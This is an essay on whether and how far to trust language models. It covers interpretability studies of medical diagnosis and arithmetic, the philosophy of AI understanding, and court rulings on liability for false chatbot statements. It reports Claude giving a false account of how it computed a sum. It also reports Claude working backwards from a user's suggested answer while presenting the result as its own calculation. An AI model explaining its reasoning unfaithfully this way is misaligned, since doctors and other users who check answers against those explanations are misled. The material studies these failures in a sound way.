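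The main path from the symptoms to "visual disturbances" ran through a group of features that normally respond to text about preeclampsia. If the model had only repeated a familiar phrase, the arrows would have run straight from the symptoms to the answer. The pregnancy features activated the preeclampsia group most strongly, followed by those for blood pressure. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, which can cause similar pain, were also active.

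The graph describes the second network, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features in Claude itself. The features for the disease's other symptoms switched off, and Claude's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease.

This result bears on grounded meaning too. Suppressing the preeclampsia features changed the answer in an intelligible way, as theories of representation require. Those theories also require the features to carry information about the disease itself, which the model could have learned only from what doctors and patients wrote.

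### What one traced case leaves open

Lindsey and colleagues chose a patient with textbook symptoms, and they warn that the case does not justify trusting a model's medical answers without a human expert. Their graphs gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published come from that quarter. Even a successful graph leaves part of the computation unexplained, which the researchers group together as error.

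Another of their patients was a 45-year-old man who had been tired and breathless for a month and whose ankles swelled in the evenings. The model suggested asking about chest pain, an excellent question because it helps distinguish heart failure from a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart. But the model's features for the second condition received only weak input from the man's symptoms, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the model was comparing the two conditions. A doctor who read only the model's answers would have found this one as sensible as the one about the pregnant woman.

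We also don't know how the model would diagnose other pregnant patients. Pregnancy should count heavily toward a diagnosis of preeclampsia, which affects only pregnant women and new mothers. But a model that gave it too much weight would rate the disease as likely in any pregnant woman with a headache. One could test for this by changing the blood pressure and liver results to normal and checking whether the preeclampsia features became less active.

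Later work covers many more patients in less detail. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) used 8,617 hospital discharge notes that professional coders had labelled by diagnosis. They found representations of 17 broad disease categories, such as diseases of the circulatory system, in all eleven open models they examined. They then pushed each model's internal state towards the right category and measured how much more probable the correct answer became. The gain was between 4 and 8 percentage points in the five Qwen models and under 2 points in the six Gemma models, two of which may have had no gain.

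These categories are much coarser than preeclampsia, but the results make it less likely that the traced case was an anomaly. The results also show that a model can carry information without using it much. In the Qwen models, the researchers could detect the disease category about equally well at almost any depth in the network, but altering its representation had a large effect only in the later layers.

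### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude adds 36 and 59. One route estimates that the answer is near 92. Another uses only the last digits and a stored table to find that the answer ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method children learn in school, but the graph for this conversation showed the same two routes as before. Lindsey and colleagues say that a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to do them through adjustments to its weights that nobody designs. Its explanation of a sum therefore may not match how it did the sum.

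Although the explanation is false, the method also works outside arithmetic problems. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in lists of references. In one list, it helped the model predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, by adding the volume number to the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two 9s, the prediction changed to 1998.

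A different example is more worrying for a doctor. Claude had to find the cosine of a large number and multiply it by 5, and the user mentioned getting 4 as the answer. Claude's written reasoning gave the cosine as 0.8, as if Claude had calculated it. According to the graph, the 0.8 came from dividing the user's 4 by 5. If a doctor mentions that she suspects gallstones, a model might work backwards from her suspicion in the same way, and she would take the result as independent support.

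Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, compared how often a model's actions succeeded with how often its explanations were accurate. In one task, the model chose compiler settings to make programs run faster, with only rough measurements of what the processor was doing. Its changes helped 72 per cent of the time, but its explanations matched the measurements only 41 per cent of the time. For example, it predicted that one program would speed up because the processor would find more of its data in fast memory. The program did run slightly faster, but the processor still failed to find its data there about 22 per cent of the time.

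In the other task, the model adjusted the settings for training a neural network and could see directly how the training was going. This time 90 per cent of its explanations matched the measurements, but only 60 per cent of its changes helped. ("Grounding" in the title means that an explanation fits the measurements, not that words have meaning of their own.) In one case, the model correctly identified why training had become unstable but chose a remedy that raised the network's error by about 50 per cent. Its explanations were equally coherent in both tasks. These results show that a good explanation is poor evidence of competence, though two tasks can't show how common such mismatches are.

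Chacón Sartori argues that genuine understanding requires actions that result from correct explanations. Trust may not require this much. As the paper notes, experienced clinicians often make diagnoses they can't fully explain, and their patients are right to rely on them. A false explanation causes harm when someone uses it to check the answer. If the model writes that its diagnosis rests on the blood pressure when it rests on the pregnancy, the doctor will measure the blood pressure again and feel reassured for no reason.

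### A score of 95 per cent

In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Queloz and Beckmann argue that the doctor can't ignore explanations and just go by the model's record. They imagine that she consults a model about a perplexing case and receives an intriguing diagnosis. The model has scored 95 per cent on a test of medical diagnosis, and they ask how far she should trust it.

They first argue that two models can get the same score for different reasons, and only one of them may deserve trust. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. The model did well, partly by relying on the actors' names. Replacing an actor's name with one that usually appeared in the opposite kind of review often reversed the model's classification.

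Medical tests have a similar weakness. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave fourteen models 3,076 medical questions, and the best two correctly answered 94.7 per cent of those from the American licensing exam. But when the researchers withheld the answer choices, average accuracy across the models fell from 82.3 to 50.9 per cent. Patients don't arrive with four options, so the lower figure is probably closer to what the doctor needs to know. It may understate the models' ability, though, because a question without options can have several defensible answers, and the grader looked for the official one. The models' accuracy doesn't seem to depend much on memory. The strongest models could reconstruct about a quarter of the questions from the answer choices alone, which suggests they had seen them before, but they did just as well on the rest.

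The doctor might therefore look for the model's record on real patients like hers, but Queloz and Beckmann reply that she doesn't know which patients those are. If her patient has preeclampsia, the relevant cases are other women with preeclampsia, including those who never had a headache. If her patient has gallstones, the relevant cases are other people with gallstones, most of whom aren't pregnant. Which similarities matter depends on the disease, which the doctor is still trying to identify. More data would not solve this problem, though it would solve the one facing the engineers who could not test flight software for long enough.

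She therefore has to ask what about the model carries over from old cases to this one. Does its answer depend on the causes and effects of the disease, or on the wording of the notes? Would it change if the medically relevant facts changed? Is the diagnosis consistent with the model's other output about treatment? Queloz and Beckmann point out that philosophers have proposed each of these abilities as an account of understanding. Someone who thinks that models only match patterns, and who avoids the word "understanding" by asking for pattern-matching that tracks the structure of the disease, is still drawing the distinction between understanding and parroting, and for the same purpose, to decide what to trust. Queloz and Beckmann call this the reintroduction argument, because the concept of understanding returns under another name.

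### Understanding in many pieces

Queloz and Beckmann do not think models understand things the way people do. When someone explains a disease well, we expect her to recognise it in a patient and to spot a colleague's mistake about it. We suppose that a single grasp of the subject underlies these abilities. In a language model, they may depend on separate mechanisms. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then tried to rhyme "out" with "soft" when completing a poem, and afterwards correctly answered that the two words don't rhyme.

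Queloz and Beckmann compare a model to a jury with new members every morning, who have only the notes that earlier panels left. Some jurors are experts, and others count how often a name comes up. The verdict emerges from all the notes, and no juror is in charge. They call this polyphony, and it makes the usual signs of understanding harder to read. A schoolboy who guesses the size of a sum probably doesn't understand addition, but in Claude the rough estimate is one part of a method that works. Other mechanisms can also override a sound one. Some models contain a mechanism that judges arguments by logical form alone, yet they tend to reject a valid argument that concludes that some apples are institutions, because other mechanisms respond to how implausible the conclusion is.

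A model may also have several ways of doing the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied how GPT-2 continues sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". They searched for a circuit, a small set of the network's internal connections, that could choose the right name with all other connections switched off. They then searched again, with a penalty for reusing connections. The two circuits they found always chose correctly. One had 1,158 connections and the other had 1,289, but the circuits shared only 96. They later found 20 circuits for this task. One circuit had only three connections, and whichever of the three was excluded, the search could still find another good circuit.

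Queloz and Beckmann rightly conclude that we can't call an answer unsound just because the circuit we know to be sound was idle. But a circuit that can do a task alone doesn't necessarily take over when another fails. Chen and colleagues also removed each circuit and left everything else running. Without the first, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, no better than guessing between two names, although more than nine-tenths of the second circuit was still in place. Other experiments on GPT-2 have found components that do compensate for a missing one, so an auditor can't assume either outcome.

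Queloz and Beckmann's definition of understanding allows for all this. A model understands what it is doing in a given case if the case correctly activates sound circuitry and that circuitry controls the output. Circuitry is sound to the extent that its states correspond non-accidentally to the parts of the subject that matter, and that the computation uses this correspondence to get things right. The circuitry may consist of several mechanisms that succeed only together, and it may differ from case to case.

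A model's understanding in this sense can be deep without reliably guiding what the model does. A model trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan contained an accurate street map, but it failed to track the taxi's location on unusually long trips and forced detours. Understanding can also be limited in scope. Queloz and Beckmann say that the preeclampsia graph supports trust only for that type of diagnosis in that type of case. They expect general circuits to support trust more widely. One example is a circuit of 28 units that the model Llama-3.1-8B uses for several kinds of addition. To find the month eight months after June, the model adds 8 and 6, gets 14 and converts the result to February.

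### The tide machine

In the 1870s William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, designed a machine that predicts tides. Each wheel turns at the rate of one regular component of the tide, such as the one the moon causes, and a cord running over pulleys adds the wheels' movements together. A harbour master who copied last year's tide table would do fairly well on some days and badly on others, but the machine can predict the tide even when the sun and moon are in a combination he has never recorded. He has good reason to ask which method produced his forecast, because that affects how far he can trust it on an unusual day.

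The machine's predictions hold for new dates because it tracks the structure of the tides, so he doesn't need to ask whether it understands them. Nor does it need grounded meaning, since its wheels stand for the movements of the sun and moon only because people built them to and read them that way. The doctor may be in the same position. She needs a model whose answers depend on the right features of the disease. This is a richer form of reliability, which combines a good record with a reason, inside the system, to expect that record to continue.

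Queloz and Beckmann could answer that this proves their point, because "tracks the structure" serves some of the same purposes as "understands". It does, but two concepts can share some purposes without being the same. If we extend their definition beyond neural networks, the tide machine seems to satisfy it. They could accept that the machine understands tides a little, but then trust would require understanding only in a sense that a machine made of brass wheels can satisfy. Searle, who denied that his adding machine understood anything, could agree with that without giving up his view.

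Queloz and Beckmann's account of polyphony also weakens the reintroduction argument. Saying that a person's answer came from understanding is useful because it tells us what else to expect from her. Queloz and Beckmann show that such expectations often fail for language models, so they tie each claim of understanding to a task, a range of cases and the conditions of use, much as engineers already define reliability by a required function and stated conditions. But they also require us to know what makes the success continue. They are right to do so, because nobody can state in advance the conditions of a case that perplexes the doctor.

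We might still want a model to have understanding in the fuller sense so that it can handle cases nobody foresaw. The tide machine can't take account of a storm, but a harbour master who understands tides looks at the sky and corrects the forecast. Similarly, a good doctor notices when a patient fits none of the diseases she has been considering. If we want a model to cope with whatever comes up, we can't list the structures it must track, and "understanding" may be the best word for what we want. But even then, we want the ability to notice when a case doesn't fit, and researchers can test for that without first deciding whether the model understands.

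*Trustworthiness and co-cognition in artificial intelligence systems*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, also argues that good performance on a fixed range of tasks isn't enough to make a system trustworthy. The system must also react specifically to the things that matter in the user's own experience. Roughly, a reaction is specific to something if the smallest change that would cause the reaction is a change in that thing. A smoke alarm that goes off when someone takes a shower doesn't react specifically to smoke, and a model that suspects preeclampsia whenever a patient is pregnant doesn't react specifically to the disease. The paper calls this kind of reaction co-cognition, but a good smoke alarm seems to react specifically to smoke without understanding anything.

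The paper holds that current systems systematically fail this test because they learn correlations, and it explains hallucinations and errors in unfamiliar conditions as examples of this failure. That claim is too sweeping, because Llama's addition circuit also came from training on examples, and it works for months and weekdays as well as for plain numbers. The paper is more persuasive when it argues that people misjudge machines because specific reactions lead them both to trust a system and to regard it as conscious. A doctor whose model keeps picking out the symptom that worries her may therefore begin to place interpersonal trust in it, when the evidence supports only object trust.

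She can't trace circuits during a consultation, but she can change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the symptoms, and see whether the answer changes. With the pregnant patient she hardly needs to trust the model, because it has only suggested a question. She can judge whether the question is sensible, ask it and test the urine for protein, which gives her some corrective control.

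A diagnosis the doctor can't check is a harder case. Internal measurements might one day help, as a warning light does. Vaidyanathan and colleagues had two raters, a surgeon in training and a medical student, compare pairs of a model's answers without knowing how the researchers had produced them. The raters preferred the answer with the stronger activation of the relevant disease category only 56 per cent of the time over all pairs, but 76 per cent of the time in the quarter of pairs where the activations differed most. For now, evidence about what happens inside a commercial model comes mostly from the company that sells it, so a doctor who relies on that evidence is also trusting the company to report it honestly.

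## The Air Canada chatbot: who answers for a false statement

A doctor who follows a model's advice is still responsible for the diagnosis. When an airline's chatbot misinforms a passenger, no professional checks the answer first, and someone has to decide who pays for the error.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, records the chatbot's answer that the airline offered reduced fares after a death in the immediate family and that people who had "already travelled" could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page stating that the airline gave no reductions after the trip. Moffatt bought a ticket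 to Toronto for 794.98 Canadian dollars and another home for $845.38, and applied for the reduction within a week. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the airline could update the chatbot. The airline offered a $200 coupon but no refund.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". This famous phrase is his interpretation of the airline's argument. He called the submission remarkable and replied that the chatbot was just part of the website.

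To win a claim of negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Rivers found that the airline owed the duty because Moffatt was its customer, and that it was negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. The airline objected that the correct policy was on another page of its site. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why that page was "inherently more trustworthy" than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of a website against another.

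This reasoning does not depend on what the chatbot understood. The chatbot may have been a simple script, since Air Canada never explained how it worked and ChatGPT had not yet come out.

Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, and $812.02 with interest and fees. (On his own figures, the damages should have been $670.88. Two of his sums are out by ten dollars, both in the airline's favour.)

### Later rulings

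In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, reached a similar result. Two doctors known on social media as Dr Rick and Dr Nick run Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments. In reply to three questions, the company's website chatbot gave the doctors three different specialist titles. Neither has trained as a specialist, and two of the titles do not exist.

Aesthetify's defence, as set out in the judgment published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, was a fuller version of Air Canada's. The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, by calculating probabilities, so no human decision lay behind its answers. It also argued that nobody could establish whether the wording of the questions, the training data or a missing safeguard had caused the error. The court replied that the chatbot was a technical means, not a third party, and that the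 company had chosen to use it. The company also plainly had control over the chatbot, since after the complaint it had added an instruction to answer neutrally and a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist. The court prohibited the false claims and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

Later that month, a Munich court held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results (LG München I, 2026). The summaries had wrongly linked two publishing companies to subscription scams and, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), contained claims found in no source. If the court had treated the summaries as ordinary search results, the publishers would have had no legal remedy. ASIS International, a security association, reports that Google will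 appeal.

A Chinese court found a provider not liable for its chatbot's false statements. A man named Liang asked the general-purpose chatbot about university admissions, got false information about a campus and objected. According to City News Service, the chatbot replied, "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan," and advised him to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost. The law firm King & Wood Mallesons explains the decision in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026). The court held that an AI system has no legal standing to make a promise, that this promise did not express the provider's will, and that Liang could not reasonably rely on it. It also held that the provider was not at fault for the error about the campus, because it had displayed clear warnings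 and used the industry's usual methods to improve accuracy, and that Liang had suffered no actual harm.

Air Canada could easily have known the truth about its own refunds, whereas the Chinese provider could not check every answer about every campus. That helps to explain why only Air Canada was at fault. It does not explain why the provider was not bound by the promise to pay 100,000 yuan for a mistake about a campus, since the provider knew its own compensation policy. The promise differs from Air Canada's statement because it was implausible. It does not sound like any company's policy, whereas a 90-day refund period sounds like something an airline would offer.

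American courts have not settled who is liable for a chatbot's false statements. The claimant lost in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case from May 2025. According to the law firm Benesch, the court was unwilling to penalise a company for a problem it was trying to solve. But Claims Journal (2026) reports that in July a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed with a defamation claim over statements by Google's Bard chatbot, including false accusations of sexual assault.

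### What answering involves

Someone who has relied on a false statement may want an explanation, an admission of blame, a remedy or a penalty. A company can provide some of these more easily than others.

An explanation of a statement may give the grounds for it or its causes. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the grounds for its answer, but the linked page contradicted it. Jülich (2026) argues in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* that a chatbot that gives a yes or no on a serious matter, such as whether a cabinet secretary is corrupt, needs a certificate that auditors can check and citizens can challenge. A program could attach such grounds without understanding them, much as a proof assistant can produce a proof for others to check. People would still need to understand the grounds to challenge them. Readers can find the slips in Rivers's arithmetic, for example, because he set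 out sums they can follow.

It is harder for a company to explain why its chatbot gave a particular answer, because it can explain only what it can learn from its records and engineers. Aesthetify said that nobody could discover why its chatbot had answered as it did. Asking the chatbot would have been little help, since a model's account of how it works can be false.

Accepting blame requires understanding that one has done wrong, and a chatbot can produce an apology without that understanding. No Air Canada employee had made the false statement, but the airline was to blame for how it ran the chatbot, and an employee could accept that blame on its behalf. Defamation law may also have to focus on the company's conduct. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* points out that this law traditionally measures fault by the speaker's state of mind,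 and suggests that courts may instead ask whether the company was reckless in designing or running the model. If the company took reasonable care, nobody may be to blame for a false statement, just as nobody may be to blame when a careful doctor makes an honest mistake.

Repair does not require the system to understand anything. Air Canada could pay Moffatt, whereas the Chinese chatbot had no money to pay Liang. A company can also prevent an error from recurring, though perhaps only narrowly. Aesthetify's filter works well against one word without any understanding of medical training, but it would not stop a false answer about prices.

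A sanction requires someone with something to lose. The Hamm court threatened Aesthetify with fines of up to €250,000 for each further violation, or detention of its managing directors. Developers can retrain a chatbot that gives false answers, but this is closer to repair than punishment, unless the chatbot minds being retrained. A system might respond to the threat of a loss without understanding the reason for it. But if a sanction is also meant to convey disapproval, its recipient must be able to understand that disapproval. The managing directors can, so the company can be held accountable in this way too.

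### Whose commitment it was

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that assertion is a social practice governed by norms, so the agents an asserter deals with must be able to sanction it. Its outputs must also have the function of describing things. They hold that the outputs of a model with only pretraining lack this function. Further training for correctness may provide it, but still leaves nobody able to sanction the model. Moffatt could sue the airline or tell friends to fly with someone else, but could do nothing that would matter to the chatbot.

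The writer of an anonymous letter makes assertions even if nobody will ever catch him. Unlike the chatbot, he is still the kind of agent others could sanction if they found him.

If Butlin and Viebahn are right, assertion requires more than grounded meaning. A model could have states that refer to airline tickets, and produce sentences whose function is to describe refund policies, without asserting anything. Unlike Pritchard's argument from belief, theirs depends on whether anyone can hold the chatbot accountable for what it writes.

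The sentence about the 90 days may still have been an assertion by the airline. Butlin and Viebahn note that people can use AI systems to generate proxy assertions, as a company uses a press officer. The comparison is imperfect, since a press officer usually passes on what someone has decided. Nobody at Air Canada seems to have decided that passengers could claim after travelling. But companies can commit themselves by mistake. If a new employee at the airline's help desk had misread the policy and given Moffatt the same answer, we would still say Air Canada had told a customer something false.

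On this view, the commitment was Air Canada's, so by Hawley's account of trustworthiness as keeping commitments, the airline was untrustworthy when it refused to pay. Rivers decided the case on negligence, not on a broken promise. But apart from the slips, he awarded Moffatt the difference between the fare paid and the bereavement fare, which is what Moffatt would have received if the airline had honoured the chatbot's answer.

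The Hangzhou court rejected this approach for Liang's chatbot, which it regarded as neither the provider's agent nor its messenger. Both views can be right, because a company commits itself only through channels it sets up to speak for it. Air Canada put its chatbot on its website to answer questions about its own services, while Liang's provider offered a tool for writing and finding information on any topic. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) think we should take seriously the idea that chatbots themselves make assertions, though they consider the objections weighty. Even if chatbots do make assertions, Air Canada may also have been committed to what its chatbot said.

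### A duty to tell the truth

Moffatt had a screenshot and a measurable loss, but many people who receive false answers have neither. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) warn about "careless speech", meaning answers that a reasonable user would take as factual but that contain subtle mistakes, leave out vital context, hide uncertainty, rely on a single school of thought or misreport their sources. One such answer may do little harm, but the harm builds up as people use the answers in science and education and developers train new models on them. Wachter and colleagues attribute the carelessness to the decisions of the companies that provide the models, not to the models themselves, which they say nobody can hold directly accountable.

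Wachter and colleagues looked for duties to tell the truth in European Union law and found only a few, mostly limited to particular professions, sectors and public bodies. The Artificial Intelligence Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, but this does not help anyone judge whether its answers are true. They therefore propose a new legal duty on providers to minimise careless speech. Providers would have to align their models with established facts, draw on a range of sources and report publicly on how they did so. They would also have to involve the public, so that no company or government became the sole judge of what is true.

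The most promising precedent they found is a German ruling from 2013. When people typed a businessman's name into Google, its autocomplete suggested "fraud" and "Scientology". The Federal Court of Justice held that these suggestions could infringe his rights, even though they only reflected other people's searches, because users expect suggestions to have some basis. But Google had to act only after someone told it of the problem.

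The German courts went further in 2026. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that the Munich court treated Google as the author of its summaries, so the company could not wait for a complaint before acting. The Hamm court likewise treated the chatbot's answers as Aesthetify's own conduct. Both rulings concern false claims about particular people or firms. The proposed duty is meant to cover harms that these rulings don't, such as a student learning a one-sided history of philosophy from a chatbot.

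The duty would be hard to enforce in those cases. A regulator could check whether a model invents references or guesses when it lacks a fact, but would find it much harder to check whether an answer about a disputed subject gives each view the weight it deserves. A model that gave every view equal space could still misrepresent the evidence. The proposal is strongest as a duty to reduce measurable failures, which is narrower than the paper's title suggests.

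### Moving the blame

As Freiman warned, calling a system trustworthy may help the people behind it escape scrutiny. Joanna Bryson, whose view Freiman summarises, argues that a system's complexity and autonomy are no excuse for losing track of who is responsible. Institutions are complex and autonomous too, and people hold them to account, often using records of who did what and why. California's legislature has taken a similar view. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), a 2025 law bars those who develop, modify or use an AI system from arguing in their defence that it "autonomously caused the harm". They may still offer evidence about whether the harm was foreseeable and whether others were also at fault.

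Courts have so far tended to blame the company when they treated its chatbot as trustworthy. Rivers found Moffatt's reliance reasonable because the airline had given customers no reason to trust its chatbot less than its other pages. Aesthetify argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes. The Hamm court replied that many people trust a computer's answers more than a person's, and that the company would hardly have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted it. But in Hangzhou, warnings that the answers might be wrong helped the provider avoid liability. A company that wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to describe its chatbot as untrustworthy.

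These rulings concern object trust, and a company can answer for its chatbot much as engineers answer for a bridge. The worry is more plausible when customers place interpersonal trust in a chatbot. A customer who feels betrayed by the chatbot itself may not think to complain to the company. A few rulings, mostly from lower courts, cannot show how often this happens.

Systems may one day answer for their own statements. Butlin and Viebahn's two requirements don't rule out a future system that might have its own money, a reputation it wanted to keep and enough understanding to accept blame. Legal standing alone would be much easier to arrange, since companies already have it. A legislature could give legal personality and a bank account to a chatbot that understood nothing. If the chatbot's owner left the account empty, customers could win judgments against it and collect nothing.

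But Air Canada would have been liable even if the chatbot could be held responsible for its own statements. Employers are normally responsible for what their staff tell customers, even though staff understand their own words and can lose their jobs over them. If a human employee had typed the sentence about the 90 days, Moffatt would have had the same claim against the airline.
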